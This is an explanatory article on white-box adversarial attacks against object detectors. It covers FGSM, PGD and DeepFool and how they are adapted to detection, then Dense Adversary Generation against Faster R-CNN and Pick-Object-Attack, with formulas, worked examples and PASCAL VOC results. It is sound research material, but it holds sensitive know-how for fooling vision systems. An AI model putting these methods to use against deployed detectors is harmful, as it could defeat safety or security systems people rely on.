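# White-box gradient and DeepFool attacks on object detectors

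## Object detectors and the two classifier attacks

Object detection means finding every object of certain known classes in an image and drawing a box around each one. Image classification is simpler because a classifier returns a single label for the whole image. Neural networks now do both, and in both tasks they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network get them wrong.

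Projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool date from early research on adversarial examples in vision, which began with classifiers. PGD repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. DeepFool estimates the nearest point at which the label would change and moves the image just past it. Both attacks need white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients. They also assume one label per image. A detector returns a variable number of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so researchers who wanted to use PGD or DeepFool against one had to redefine what the attack should change.

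### One image through a detector

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) presented a detector of the same name. Given a 1000 × 600 pixel street photograph of a person, a car and a stop sign, the detector first uses a stack of convolutional layers to produce a feature map, a coarse grid of about 60 × 40 positions that each summarise a patch of the image. At every position, it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. This gives roughly 20,000 anchors for the photograph, most of which lie over road, sky or wall.

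A small sub-network, the region proposal network, then computes two kinds of output for each anchor. One is objectness, the estimated probability that the anchor holds an object of any class at all. The other is a set of four offsets, which shift and stretch the anchor so that it fits the object better. For an anchor with centre xₐ and width wₐ, and a predicted box with centre x and width w, the horizontal pair is

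horizontal offset = (x − xₐ) / wₐ

width offset = log(w / wₐ)

and the vertical pair has the same form. An anchor 128 pixels wide with a horizontal offset of 0.1 and a width offset of 0.2 moves 12.8 pixels to the right and grows to about 156 pixels.

There are now about 20,000 candidate boxes, and dozens of them may sit on the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues set the limit at an overlap of 0.7, which left about 2,000 boxes per image, called proposals. At test time they passed only the 300 best to the second stage. For each proposal, this stage pools the matching region of the feature map, computes a score for every class and for "background", and adjusts the box once more. A logit is a class score before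 the network converts it into a probability.

The detector applies two filters to these boxes before output. A confidence threshold drops boxes whose best class score is low, and another round of NMS, applied to each class separately, removes the remaining duplicates. Ideally, three boxes are left.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the process in a general form that fits most detectors of this generation. The network generates a large number S of candidates. Each candidate consists of a centre, a width and height, an objectness probability between 0 and 1, and a vector of K class probabilities. Thresholding and NMS then select the final detections from these candidates.

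### Two stages or one

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which generates proposals and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and compute boxes and classes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN is old for the field, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still presents it as a good choice where precision matters.

YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, for only 98 candidates in total. Each box has a confidence, defined as the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. YOLO also predicts one set of class probabilities per cell (20 probabilities in the original experiments) and multiplies them by a box's confidence to score that box for each class. The confidence therefore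 combines the presence of an object with the quality of the fit, two things Faster R-CNN keeps separate.

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) uses a fixed set of default boxes, similar to anchors, spread over feature maps of different resolutions so that some suit small objects and others large ones. For each box, the network computes class scores and four offsets. It has a background class instead of a separate objectness output. *Automatic individual pig detection and tracking in surveillance videos* (2018), which adapts SSD to pig pens, gives the total as 8,732 default boxes. With 20 object classes plus background, the network outputs 25 numbers per box and about 218,000 per image, whereas a classifier for the same classes would output 20. SSD ran at 59 frames per second, compared with 7 for Faster R-CNN, at about the same accuracy.

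Two-stage and one-stage detectors give an attacker different targets. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD have no proposals to corrupt. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, cite earlier experiments in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack, and link this to features that draw on a smaller area of the image. The targets change again in later designs, since detection transformers don't use NMS and heatmap detectors mark object centres pixel by pixel.

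### The training loss

A detector learns from images in which people have drawn the correct boxes, known as ground truth. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Chow and colleagues write it as a sum of three terms:

L = L(objectness) + L(box) + L(class)

The objectness term usually has the form −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where q is the predicted objectness and p is 1 if the candidate should contain an object and 0 otherwise. A candidate on a real car adds about 0.1 to the loss if q = 0.9 and about 2.3 if q = 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues give the box term as the squared difference between predicted and true coordinates, and mention variants that grow less steeply for large errors. The class term is the cross-entropy used in classifiers, which rises as the predicted probability of the correct class falls.

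Each candidate needs a target before these terms can be computed. Ren and colleagues count an anchor as positive if it overlaps a true box by more than 0.7 and as negative if it overlaps every true box by less than 0.3. They ignore most anchors in between, and the box term applies only to positive anchors. SSD counts a default box as positive above an overlap of 0.5, and its loss has two terms because a background class replaces the separate objectness term. In YOLO most grid cells are empty, and their combined gradient, which pushes confidence towards zero, would outweigh the gradient from the few cells that contain objects. Redmon and colleagues therefore multiply the confidence loss for boxes without an object by 0.5 and the box term by 5.

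The loss matters to an attacker because it is differentiable with respect to the image as well as the weights. Instead of updating the weights as in training, the attacker holds them fixed and uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. Backpropagation computes this gradient as it does in training, but continues one layer further to the input. The attacker can target the full sum of loss terms or a single term, and can increase or decrease it.

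### IoU, average precision and the two meanings of mAP

"Overlap" has a precise meaning in detection. The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Even a small shift can lower it substantially. If a true box is 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

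A predicted box counts as a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it is a false positive. A true box that no prediction matches is a false negative. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which never lowers recall but usually lowers precision.

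Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as one number per class. *The Big Data Myth* (2023), a paper on training detectors with synthetic images, describes the usual computation. The evaluator calculates precision and recall at many confidence thresholds and plots precision against recall. To smooth the curve, the evaluator replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that or any higher recall. AP is the mean of these values at the 101 recall levels 0, 0.01, ..., 1.

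Mean average precision (mAP) has two meanings in the literature. For PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, it is the mean of the class APs at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. For COCO, a larger and harder benchmark, it is the average of that figure over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Segmentation is All You Need* (2019) reproduces COCO's list of metrics, which labels the ten-threshold average the "primary challenge metric" and the figure at 0.50 the "PASCAL VOC metric". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that COCO prefers the average because it rewards accurate boxes. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, describes the ten-threshold average as the community's standard measure of progress and notes large gaps between it and the score at 0.50.

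Papers on attacks use both conventions and sometimes swap the names. Chow and colleagues use "mAP" for the mean over classes. Nguyen and colleagues call the class mean at a fixed threshold γ "AP@γ" and keep "mAP" for the average over thresholds. The shifted box from above, with an IoU of 0.67, is a correct detection at four of COCO's ten thresholds and a false positive at the other six. An attack that only shifted every box sideways by a fifth of its width could therefore leave mAP unchanged under the PASCAL VOC definition but lower it substantially under COCO's.

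An attacker cannot follow the gradient of mAP, because AP is computed by sorting and counting, and a tiny change in one pixel normally leaves it unchanged. Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, distinguish a loss, which must be differentiable because training uses its gradient, from a metric, which people compute afterwards to judge the result. The loss is an imperfect stand-in for mAP. Redmon and colleagues concede that their squared error "does not perfectly align with our goal of maximizing average precision". An attack that raises the loss and then reports the fall in mAP has the same mismatch.

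### White-box access and the size of a change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume an adversary with complete access to the network, including its architecture and all its parameters. They consider this assumption realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and transfer the result to the original. The assumption is also useful for studying detectors, because if an attack fails despite full access, the attacker's lack of knowledge about the model cannot be the reason.

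Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace the photograph with a different one. Researchers measure the size of a change with one of three norms, applied to the difference between the altered image and the original:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image.

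The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. The choice of norm affects how changes compare in size. Consider a 300 × 300 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives an L∞ change of 0.004, an L2 change of about 2.0 and an L0 change of 90,000 pixels. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ change of 1, an L2 change of about 1.7 and an L0 change of 1 pixel. The two changes are nearly the same size in L2, although only the white pixel is visible.

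Perturbation sizes are easy to misread when comparing papers, for two reasons. First, some papers scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 in one is 0.031 in another. Second, L2 grows with image size. Changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 of 2.0 at 300 × 300 pixels and about 5.3 at 1000 × 600, and detectors often work on images that large. Carlini and Wagner add that no norm perfectly measures what people notice.

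### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For an image x with correct label y, a model with weights θ and a loss L, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry for every value in the image, whose sign shows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

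The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. For a small change η, the loss is roughly L(x) plus the dot product of η with the gradient. Under an L∞ limit, each value can move independently by at most ε, so the dot product is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. For logistic regression, whose score is linear, this step is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on handwritten 3s and 7s, where FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error of such a model from 1.6% to 99%. They explain the large effect of tiny changes by the number of values in the image. If the image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the step shifts a linear score by εmn. The shift grows with n even though no single value moves further, and a photograph of 1000 × 600 pixels has 1.8 million values.

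FGSM also has a targeted form, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the untargeted one. The attacker picks a wrong label t and goes down the loss for that label instead of up the loss for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

A network is not really linear, and a full step of ε may overshoot the region in which the gradient was informative. Carlini and Wagner describe the remedy of Kurakin and colleagues, who took several smaller steps, kept the result within ε and got better results than with one step. PGD is this idea in general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update, which with the current image written as xₜ is

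xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget by clipping in the L∞ case. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and receives four upward steps would reach 0.54, but the projection clips it to 0.53. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can come back down, which can't happen in FGSM because it takes only one step.

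Mądry and colleagues treat an attack as an optimisation problem, the search for the allowed change with the highest loss. A neural network's loss can have many local maxima, and PGD might get stuck in a poor one. To test how much this matters, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR10, two datasets of small images. The final images were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The result is not guaranteed to hold for a detector, because they tested classifiers that give each small image one label, while a detector's loss adds up terms from thousands of candidates.

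### DeepFool for two classes

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) developed DeepFool to measure how robust a classifier is. An attack that merely succeeds is of little use for this, so they needed to find the smallest change that alters the label. They began with a case where this change can be calculated exactly using geometry.

Let a classifier have two classes and a linear score f(x) = wᵀx + b, where wᵀx is the dot product of w and x. It assigns one class if f is positive and the other if f is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where f = 0, a flat surface at right angles to w. Starting from an image x₀, the attacker wants the shortest change r for which f(x₀ + r) = 0. Any part of r that runs parallel to the boundary adds length and leaves f unchanged, so the best r points along w and has the form r = λw. Substituting this gives f(x₀) + λ‖w‖² = 0, where ‖w‖ is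 the L2 length of w, and therefore

r = −( f(x₀) / ‖w‖² ) · w

with length |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖. This length is the distance from the image to the boundary. With w = (3, 4) and f(x₀) = 10, for instance, ‖w‖ is 5, the distance is 2 and the change is (−1.2, −1.6).

That change lands the image on the boundary, where f is 0 and neither class scores higher. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final change by an overshoot factor of 1 + η. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used η = 0.02. In the example, the score ends at −0.2, just past the boundary.

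A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear at the current image, with the gradient ∇f in place of w. It takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, then linearises again at the new image and repeats until the label changes. The DeepFool paper notes that this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation, applied to a problem with many more unknowns than equations.

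### DeepFool for several classes

With more than two classes the network has one score fₖ for each class k and returns the class with the highest. Write f₀ for the score of the class that the image starts in. The boundary with a rival class k lies where fₖ = f₀, so what counts is the difference between the two scores and the gradient of that difference. One iteration runs as follows:

1. For every rival class k, compute the lead |fₖ − f₀| and the gradient difference wₖ = ∇fₖ − ∇f₀ at the current image.
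2. Estimate the distance to that class's boundary as |fₖ − f₀| / ‖wₖ‖.
3. Choose the class with the smallest distance and call it l.
4. Move the image by ( |fₗ − f₀| / ‖wₗ‖² ) · wₗ.

The loop stops as soon as the label changes, and the overshoot factor then scales the sum of all the steps.

The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose that an image's true class leads two rivals by these margins:

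| Rival class | Lead of the true class | Norm of the gradient difference | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

DeepFool moves towards class B because the lead over B shrinks two and a half times as fast per unit of movement as the lead over class A, which makes B's boundary closer. A method that used only scores would choose A, the runner-up. With the overshoot, the step has length 0.612 and, in the linear approximation, turns B's deficit of 1.5 into a lead of 0.03.

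DeepFool is greedy, moving toward the nearest boundary at each iteration, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change. It also needs a gradient for every rival class at every iteration, which is why the implementation in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, lets the user restrict the number of classes. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), it works only without a target, so the attacker cannot choose the new class.

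DeepFool's changes to an image are very small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of each change by the L2 length of the image and averaged the ratio over the test set. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, the average was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. The comparison favours DeepFool somewhat because it uses the L2 norm, which DeepFool minimises, while FGSM works under an L∞ limit and Goodfellow and colleagues designed it for speed. Still, the choice of norm alone probably doesn't explain a 25-fold difference.

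DeepFool also has versions for other norms. For L∞, the distance becomes |fₖ − f₀| divided by the sum of the absolute entries of wₖ, and the step moves every value by that distance in the direction of the sign of wₗ. This is an FGSM step on the difference between two scores, except that the linear approximation, rather than the attacker, determines the step's length.

### Most damage or smallest change

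PGD and DeepFool nevertheless solve opposite problems. In PGD the budget is fixed and the damage is the unknown:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In DeepFool the damage is fixed, at one changed label, and the size of the change is the unknown:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

If the linear approximation holds for the image in the table, an L2 budget of 0.5 is too small for any attack, including an L2 version of PGD, because the nearest boundary is 0.6 away. With a budget of 2, PGD would succeed early and keep raising the loss until its steps ran out, ending with an image that the network gets wrong with high confidence. DeepFool would stop at 0.612 in both cases, with an image that the network only just gets wrong.

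A PGD experiment measures the share of images that the attack broke at a stated ε, and this figure can't be interpreted without it. A DeepFool experiment gives a distance for each image, namely the size of the perturbation it found. Counting the distances below any budget in the same norm gives a lower bound on how many images an ideal attacker could break with that budget, because DeepFool may have missed smaller perturbations.

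### What breaks on a detector

Both problems refer to the "label of x", but a detector does not assign a single label to an image. The street photograph produces 98, 8,732 or about 20,000 candidate boxes depending on the network, and several of them cover the car. This is partly by design. Liu and colleagues match every default box that overlaps an object sufficiently, so that SSD learns to give high scores to several overlapping boxes. An attack that pushes the best car box below the threshold may therefore have no visible effect, because NMS then keeps the second-best box, which it had been deleting in favour of the best one.

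DeepFool has a more basic problem, because a detector has no single decision boundary. A classifier's label changes as soon as the image crosses the boundary with any rival class, so it makes sense to move toward the nearest one. Making a car disappear from a detector's output requires the image to be across the boundaries of all the candidate boxes on the car at once. The nearest boundary is therefore a poor guide, and a step that removes one candidate may bring another back. If the attacker instead counts any change in the output as a success, the nearest boundary might belong to a patch of wall with a score of 0.49 under a threshold of 0.50, and the smallest successful change would add one low-confidence false box.

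The list of candidates also depends on the image under attack because, as Ren and colleagues note, the region proposal network computes its boxes from the input. After each step of PGD or DeepFool, the proposals shift and some in the top 300 are replaced, so proposal 17 at one iteration may not be proposal 17 at the next. An attacker has to choose between fixing the list at the start and recomputing it at every step. In one of their training schemes, which is included in their published Python code, Ren and colleagues treat the proposal boxes as constants and leave out the derivative with respect to the box coordinates. An attacker who backpropagates in the same way gets an incomplete gradient, which omits how changing a pixel would move the proposals.

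Thresholds, NMS and the cut to 300 proposals are hard selections, which either keep a box or delete it. Their output stays the same under most small changes to the image and then jumps, so they provide no useful gradient. Attackers therefore work on the raw scores before selection, but success depends on the output after selection, and the change in loss can be a poor guide to whether a box is removed. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering one car's score from 0.95 to 0.55 raises the loss much more than lowering another's from 0.51 to 0.49, but only the second car disappears from the output.

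Attacks on detectors can reuse the update rule of a classifier attack. Chow and colleagues' own attacks use PGD's signed step and projection, with a detection loss in place of the classifier's. They conclude from the multi-task nature of detection that attack techniques for classifiers are not applicable to detectors, which is too strong as applied to the update rule. The choice of outputs to attack does have to change, and therefore so do the loss and the test for when to stop.

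## Dense Adversary Generation against Faster R-CNN

Faster R-CNN classifies each proposal separately, so an attacker can reuse much of what works on classifiers. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated every proposal as a separate classification problem and searched for one change to the image that makes the detector misclassify all of them. They named the method Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and presented their work as the first systematic study of the problem, meaning the first on a large dataset. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, go further and call DAG the first attack on object detectors.

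DAG also works on semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The attack differs between the two tasks only in its target set, the list of outputs whose predictions it tries to change. In segmentation the target set is all the pixels, and in detection it is a selection of proposals. For an image classifier, it would contain only the whole image. Detection is harder to set up because an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes, so the attacker has to choose which ones to include.

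### The loss

Let f(t, c) be the logit for class c on proposal t. Every proposal tₙ in the target set has a correct class lₙ, and the attacker assigns it a wrong class l′ₙ. The loss is

L = Σₙ [ f(tₙ, lₙ) − f(tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

The attacker changes the image to reduce L, which lowers the scores of the correct classes and raises those of the assigned wrong ones. The attack does not use the objectness and box terms of the training loss. DAG is therefore mainly a mislabelling attack, which tries to change an object's class without moving its box.

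For each image, Xie and colleagues choose the wrong classes by randomly shuffling the list of classes so that none stays in its place, and they apply the same shuffle to every proposal. If it sends "car" to "sheep", the attack pushes every proposal on every car towards "sheep". This probably makes the attack easier, since two proposals on the same car share most of their pixels and separate random draws could pull those pixels in different directions. The shuffle as defined includes background, which brings PASCAL VOC to 21 classes. Each object class therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being sent to background, in which case the attack tries to make the detector miss those objects.

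DAG uses logits, although probabilities would also work. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that attacks on logits tend to succeed much more often than attacks on probabilities against some defended networks. When a network is very confident, its top probability is close to 1 and barely responds to small changes in the image, so the gradient of that probability is almost zero, but the logits can still have a useful gradient.

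### One iteration

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Classify every proposal in the target set on the current image. The proposals that still get their correct class form the active target set.
2. For each active proposal, take the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the gradient of the correct class's logit, both with respect to the image. Add these up over all active proposals.
3. Scale the sum so that its largest absolute entry is γ = 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.
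4. Add the result to the image.

The run ends when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations. Suppose that the target set for a street photograph has three proposals, and that the permutation sends "car" to "sheep" and "person" to "boat":

| Proposal | Correct class | Assigned wrong class | Highest-scoring class | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the car | car, 6.0 | sheep, 1.0 | car | yes |
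| 2, on the car | car, 4.0 | sheep, 3.5 | bus, 4.2 | no |
| 3, on the person | person, 5.0 | boat, 0.5 | person | yes |

Only proposals 1 and 3 contribute to the next step. Proposal 2 is excluded because the correct class, "car", is no longer its top class, even though the assigned class, "sheep", isn't either. If a later step makes "car" the top class again, proposal 2 becomes active again. Reviewers therefore disagree about whether DAG is a targeted attack. Wiyatno and colleagues call it targeted because every proposal has an assigned class, while Chow and colleagues call it untargeted because the class is random and any error is enough.

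Step 3 scales the summed gradient, whereas PGD takes only the sign of each entry. If the largest entry is 0.02, DAG multiplies every entry by 25, so the pixel value with that entry moves by 0.5 and one with an entry of 0.008 moves by 0.2. PGD would move both by the same amount. DAG's changes are therefore more concentrated. In Chow and colleagues' tests, DAG altered about 49% of the pixels, compared with about 98% for their own attack, which uses the sign.

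The active set also shifts the attack between objects as it runs. The sum is unweighted, so a large car with hundreds of proposals can outweigh a distant person with ten. Once the car's proposals have changed class, they leave the sum. The next step then targets only the person, and at full size, because DAG rescales every step to the same maximum. Xie and colleagues found that the number of active proposals fell sharply in the early iterations.

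### A limit on steps instead of a budget

DAG has no perturbation budget ε and never projects the image back towards the original. The only cap comes from the step limit, since 150 steps of at most 0.5 can move a pixel value by at most 75 of the 255 levels. A change that large would be easy to see, but runs usually stop far earlier, and fewer than 1% of images still had active proposals after 150 steps. Runs averaged 47.05 iterations for a Faster R-CNN built on ZFNet, a small image network, and 41.42 for one built on the larger VGG16, so a pixel value could shift by at most about 24 or 21 levels in an average run. Chow and colleagues measured an average L∞ change of 0.024, or about 6 levels.

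The number of iterations varies widely between images. Wei and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that needed one iteration and one of a motorbike that needed 81, by which point the perturbation was obvious. PGD's projection would have kept the motorbike's perturbation small, but the attack might have failed. Wei and colleagues also write that DAG often needs 150 to 200 iterations, which matches a remark in Xie and colleagues' introduction. But those figures are the iteration limits for detection and segmentation, and the measured averages are much lower.

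Xie and colleagues say that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have many more potential targets. Their average iteration counts support this only in part. Attacking a segmentation network based on AlexNet took 31.78 iterations, fewer than for either detector, but attacking one based on VGG16 took 54.02, more than for the VGG16 detector.

### Comparison with DeepFool

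For each active proposal, DAG adds the gradient of one logit minus the gradient of another. DeepFool uses the same difference to reach a decision boundary, but it moves towards the nearest rival class, while DAG moves towards the class the permutation assigned, however far away it is. The stopping rule partly compensates for this, because DAG stops working on a proposal once it is misclassified as any class. For example, it stops if the path towards "sheep" crosses the boundary with "bus".

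DeepFool and DAG also set step size differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two-class version of DeepFool as gradient descent with a step size that adapts automatically. The largest entry in DAG's step is always 0.5, whether the remaining proposals are far from changing class or close to it.

DeepFool's calculation would be hard to apply to a whole target set. Every proposal has its own nearest class and its own distance to the boundary, so a step that takes one proposal just past its boundary may be too short for another. With 3,000 proposals and 20 rival classes each, DeepFool would also need up to 60,000 separate gradients per iteration. DAG needs only one backward pass, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. However, DAG does not try to minimise the perturbation, so the perturbation's size is not a clear measure of robustness.

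### Proposals that change under attack

DAG fixes its target set before the first iteration, using proposals from the original image, but the detector generates new proposals for the altered image. An attack can therefore cause the detector to misclassify every target and still fail, because the detector may correctly classify a new box on the same object. In their conference slides, Xie and colleagues give this as the reason for making the proposals dense.

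Dense Adversary Generation raised the NMS threshold in the region proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack. For boxes 100 pixels wide, this means NMS removes only copies shifted sideways by less than about 5 pixels, instead of about 18. The average number of proposals rose from around 300 to around 3,000. Mohamad Nezami, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020), in *Pick-Object-Attack*, describe this change as also raising the upper limit on the number of boxes, which fits with the original detector's limit of 300 proposals at test time.

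With so many proposals, almost any box that the detector might generate on the altered image lies within a few pixels of one already attacked. Neighbouring boxes cover nearly the same pixels, so an error on one is likely to carry over to the other. This heuristic guarantees nothing about the new boxes, but Xie and colleagues tested it by varying the threshold. When they kept more proposals, the detector's mAP fell further and the attack took more iterations.

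They then keep a proposal in the target set only if its IoU with the closest true object and its confidence for that object's class are both above 0.1. Both limits are low, so the set includes many poor boxes. A proposal with a confidence of 0.15 for "car" and 0.85 for "background" is not active at the start, but it joins the sum if the altered image ever makes "car" its top class. If a proposal meets both conditions for several objects, it takes the class of the one it overlaps most. Wiyatno and colleagues instead describe this last rule as keeping only the best-overlapping proposal for each object. An implementation built that way would lose the density that the method relies on.

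Chow and colleagues argue that DAG cannot extend to one-stage detectors because it depends on manipulating the region proposal network. This is true of the procedure as published, but the loss needs only a list of boxes with class scores. SSD has such a list, and its default boxes are fixed, so the problem of changing proposals would not arise. Later researchers used DAG to test SSD models and as a baseline for attacks on CenterNet, a detector without proposals.

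### Results on PASCAL VOC

Xie and colleagues attacked four publicly available versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. Two used ZFNet (ZF) and two used VGG16 (VGG). One of each pair had learned from the 2007 training images only, and the other from the 2007 and 2012 images together (0712). The table gives mAP in per cent:

| Detector | Original images | After the shuffled perturbation | After DAG |
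|---|---|---|---|
| FR-ZF-07 | 58.70 | 58.33 | 3.61 |
| FR-ZF-0712 | 61.07 | 60.94 | 1.95 |
| FR-VGG-07 | 69.14 | 68.68 | 5.92 |
| FR-VGG-0712 | 72.07 | 71.97 | 3.36 |

Any noise might confuse a detector, so as a control, Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of each finished perturbation and added it to the image again. They did this three times and averaged the results. Shuffling preserves the perturbation's values, and therefore its size in every norm, but destroys its spatial pattern. The shuffled perturbations lowered the detectors' mAP by less than half a point, so the damage from the original perturbations comes from their spatial pattern.

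Xie and colleagues also conclude that detectors with more training data are often more sensitive to the attack, since both 0712 models scored higher than their counterparts before the attack and lower after it. The evidence is thin because it comes from two pairs of models, whose scores after the attack differ by 1.7 and 2.6 points.

They measured visibility as the root mean square of the colour change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over the test set was 0.0024 for FR-ZF-07 and 0.0015 for FR-VGG-07. The FR-VGG-07 average is about 0.2 of a brightness level per colour value. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the attacked image would round away every change smaller than half a level. The algorithm clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 but doesn't round them, so the attack might be weaker on saved images than the table suggests.

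Two other groups ran DAG and got similar results. Wei and colleagues reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 70% to 5%, at 9.3 seconds per image. Chow and colleagues reduced another from 67.37% to 3.56%, at 7.99 seconds per image, which made DAG the slowest of the four attacks they compared. They also found that its perturbations are sensitive to resizing. When they computed the attack on 600 × 600 pixel images and enlarged them to 800 × 800 before detection, it still reduced the mAP from 67.76% to 13.75%. When they shrank the images to 300 × 300 instead, it reduced the mAP only from 65.33% to 62.89%.

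DAG's perturbations transfer poorly between architectures. Those computed on FR-ZF-07 lowered FR-VGG-07's score only from 69.14% to 66.01%, and those Wei and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD's only from 68% to 64%. The FR-ZF-07 perturbations did much more damage to FR-ZF-0712, which has the same architecture but different training data, lowering its score from 61.07% to 22.15%.

### Pick-Object-Attack

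DAG changes the label of every object in the image, which an attacker may not want. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues targeted only the boxes of one class, such as "sign", and tried to leave all other labels unchanged. Their detector was a Faster R-CNN trained on Visual Genome, a dataset with 1,600 object classes.

The attack first builds a mask that covers all boxes of the chosen class on the original image. Only pixels inside the mask may change. In the untargeted version, the loss is the sum of −log p over the boxes that currently have the chosen class, where p is the probability of that class. The attacker increases this loss. In the targeted version, p is the probability of a new class chosen by the attacker, who decreases the loss. Each step is the gradient multiplied by a fixed learning rate of 10,000, and the attack runs for at most 60 iterations. As in DAG, there is no perturbation budget.

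Pick-Object-Attack handles changing proposals more simply than DAG. It runs the detector again at every iteration and recomputes the list of boxes to attack, so it doesn't need 3,000 proposals. An untargeted attack succeeds when none of the currently detected boxes has the chosen class. A targeted attack must also produce at least one box with the new class. If the chosen class disappears before the new one appears, the attack continues on whichever box overlapping the mask has the highest probability for the new class.

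Mohamad Nezami and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images. For the targeted version, they used ten random new classes per image. They attacked either the class of the most confident detection or the class with the most boxes. The mAP in the table covers objects outside the mask and uses the detector's original predictions as ground truth, so 100% would mean that nothing outside the mask had changed.

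| Attack | Success rate | mAP outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, most confident | 98.40% | 95.47% |
| Untargeted, most frequent | 95.30% | 94.20% |
| Targeted, most frequent | 89.90% | 86.09% |
| Targeted, most confident | 76.97% | 91.97% |

The loss contains no term that protects the other objects. Their labels mostly survive because the mask keeps the changes away from them, but they survive less often when the mask is large or the perturbation is strong. The success rate in the last row is low mainly because, in 1,750 of the 2,303 failures, the detector no longer produced any box overlapping the mask, which left the attack with nothing to relabel. Without those cases, the success rate is 93.30%.

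The untargeted attacks also succeeded with changes about a third as large in L2 norm as those from a DAG baseline. That baseline is a variant of Xie and colleagues' algorithm that pushes all boxes towards one random class, uses log-probabilities instead of logits, and has 120 iterations. It succeeded on 79.80% of images under a strict rule that no box may keep any class found in the original image. This figure is weak evidence about the original DAG, which Xie and colleagues evaluated by mAP.

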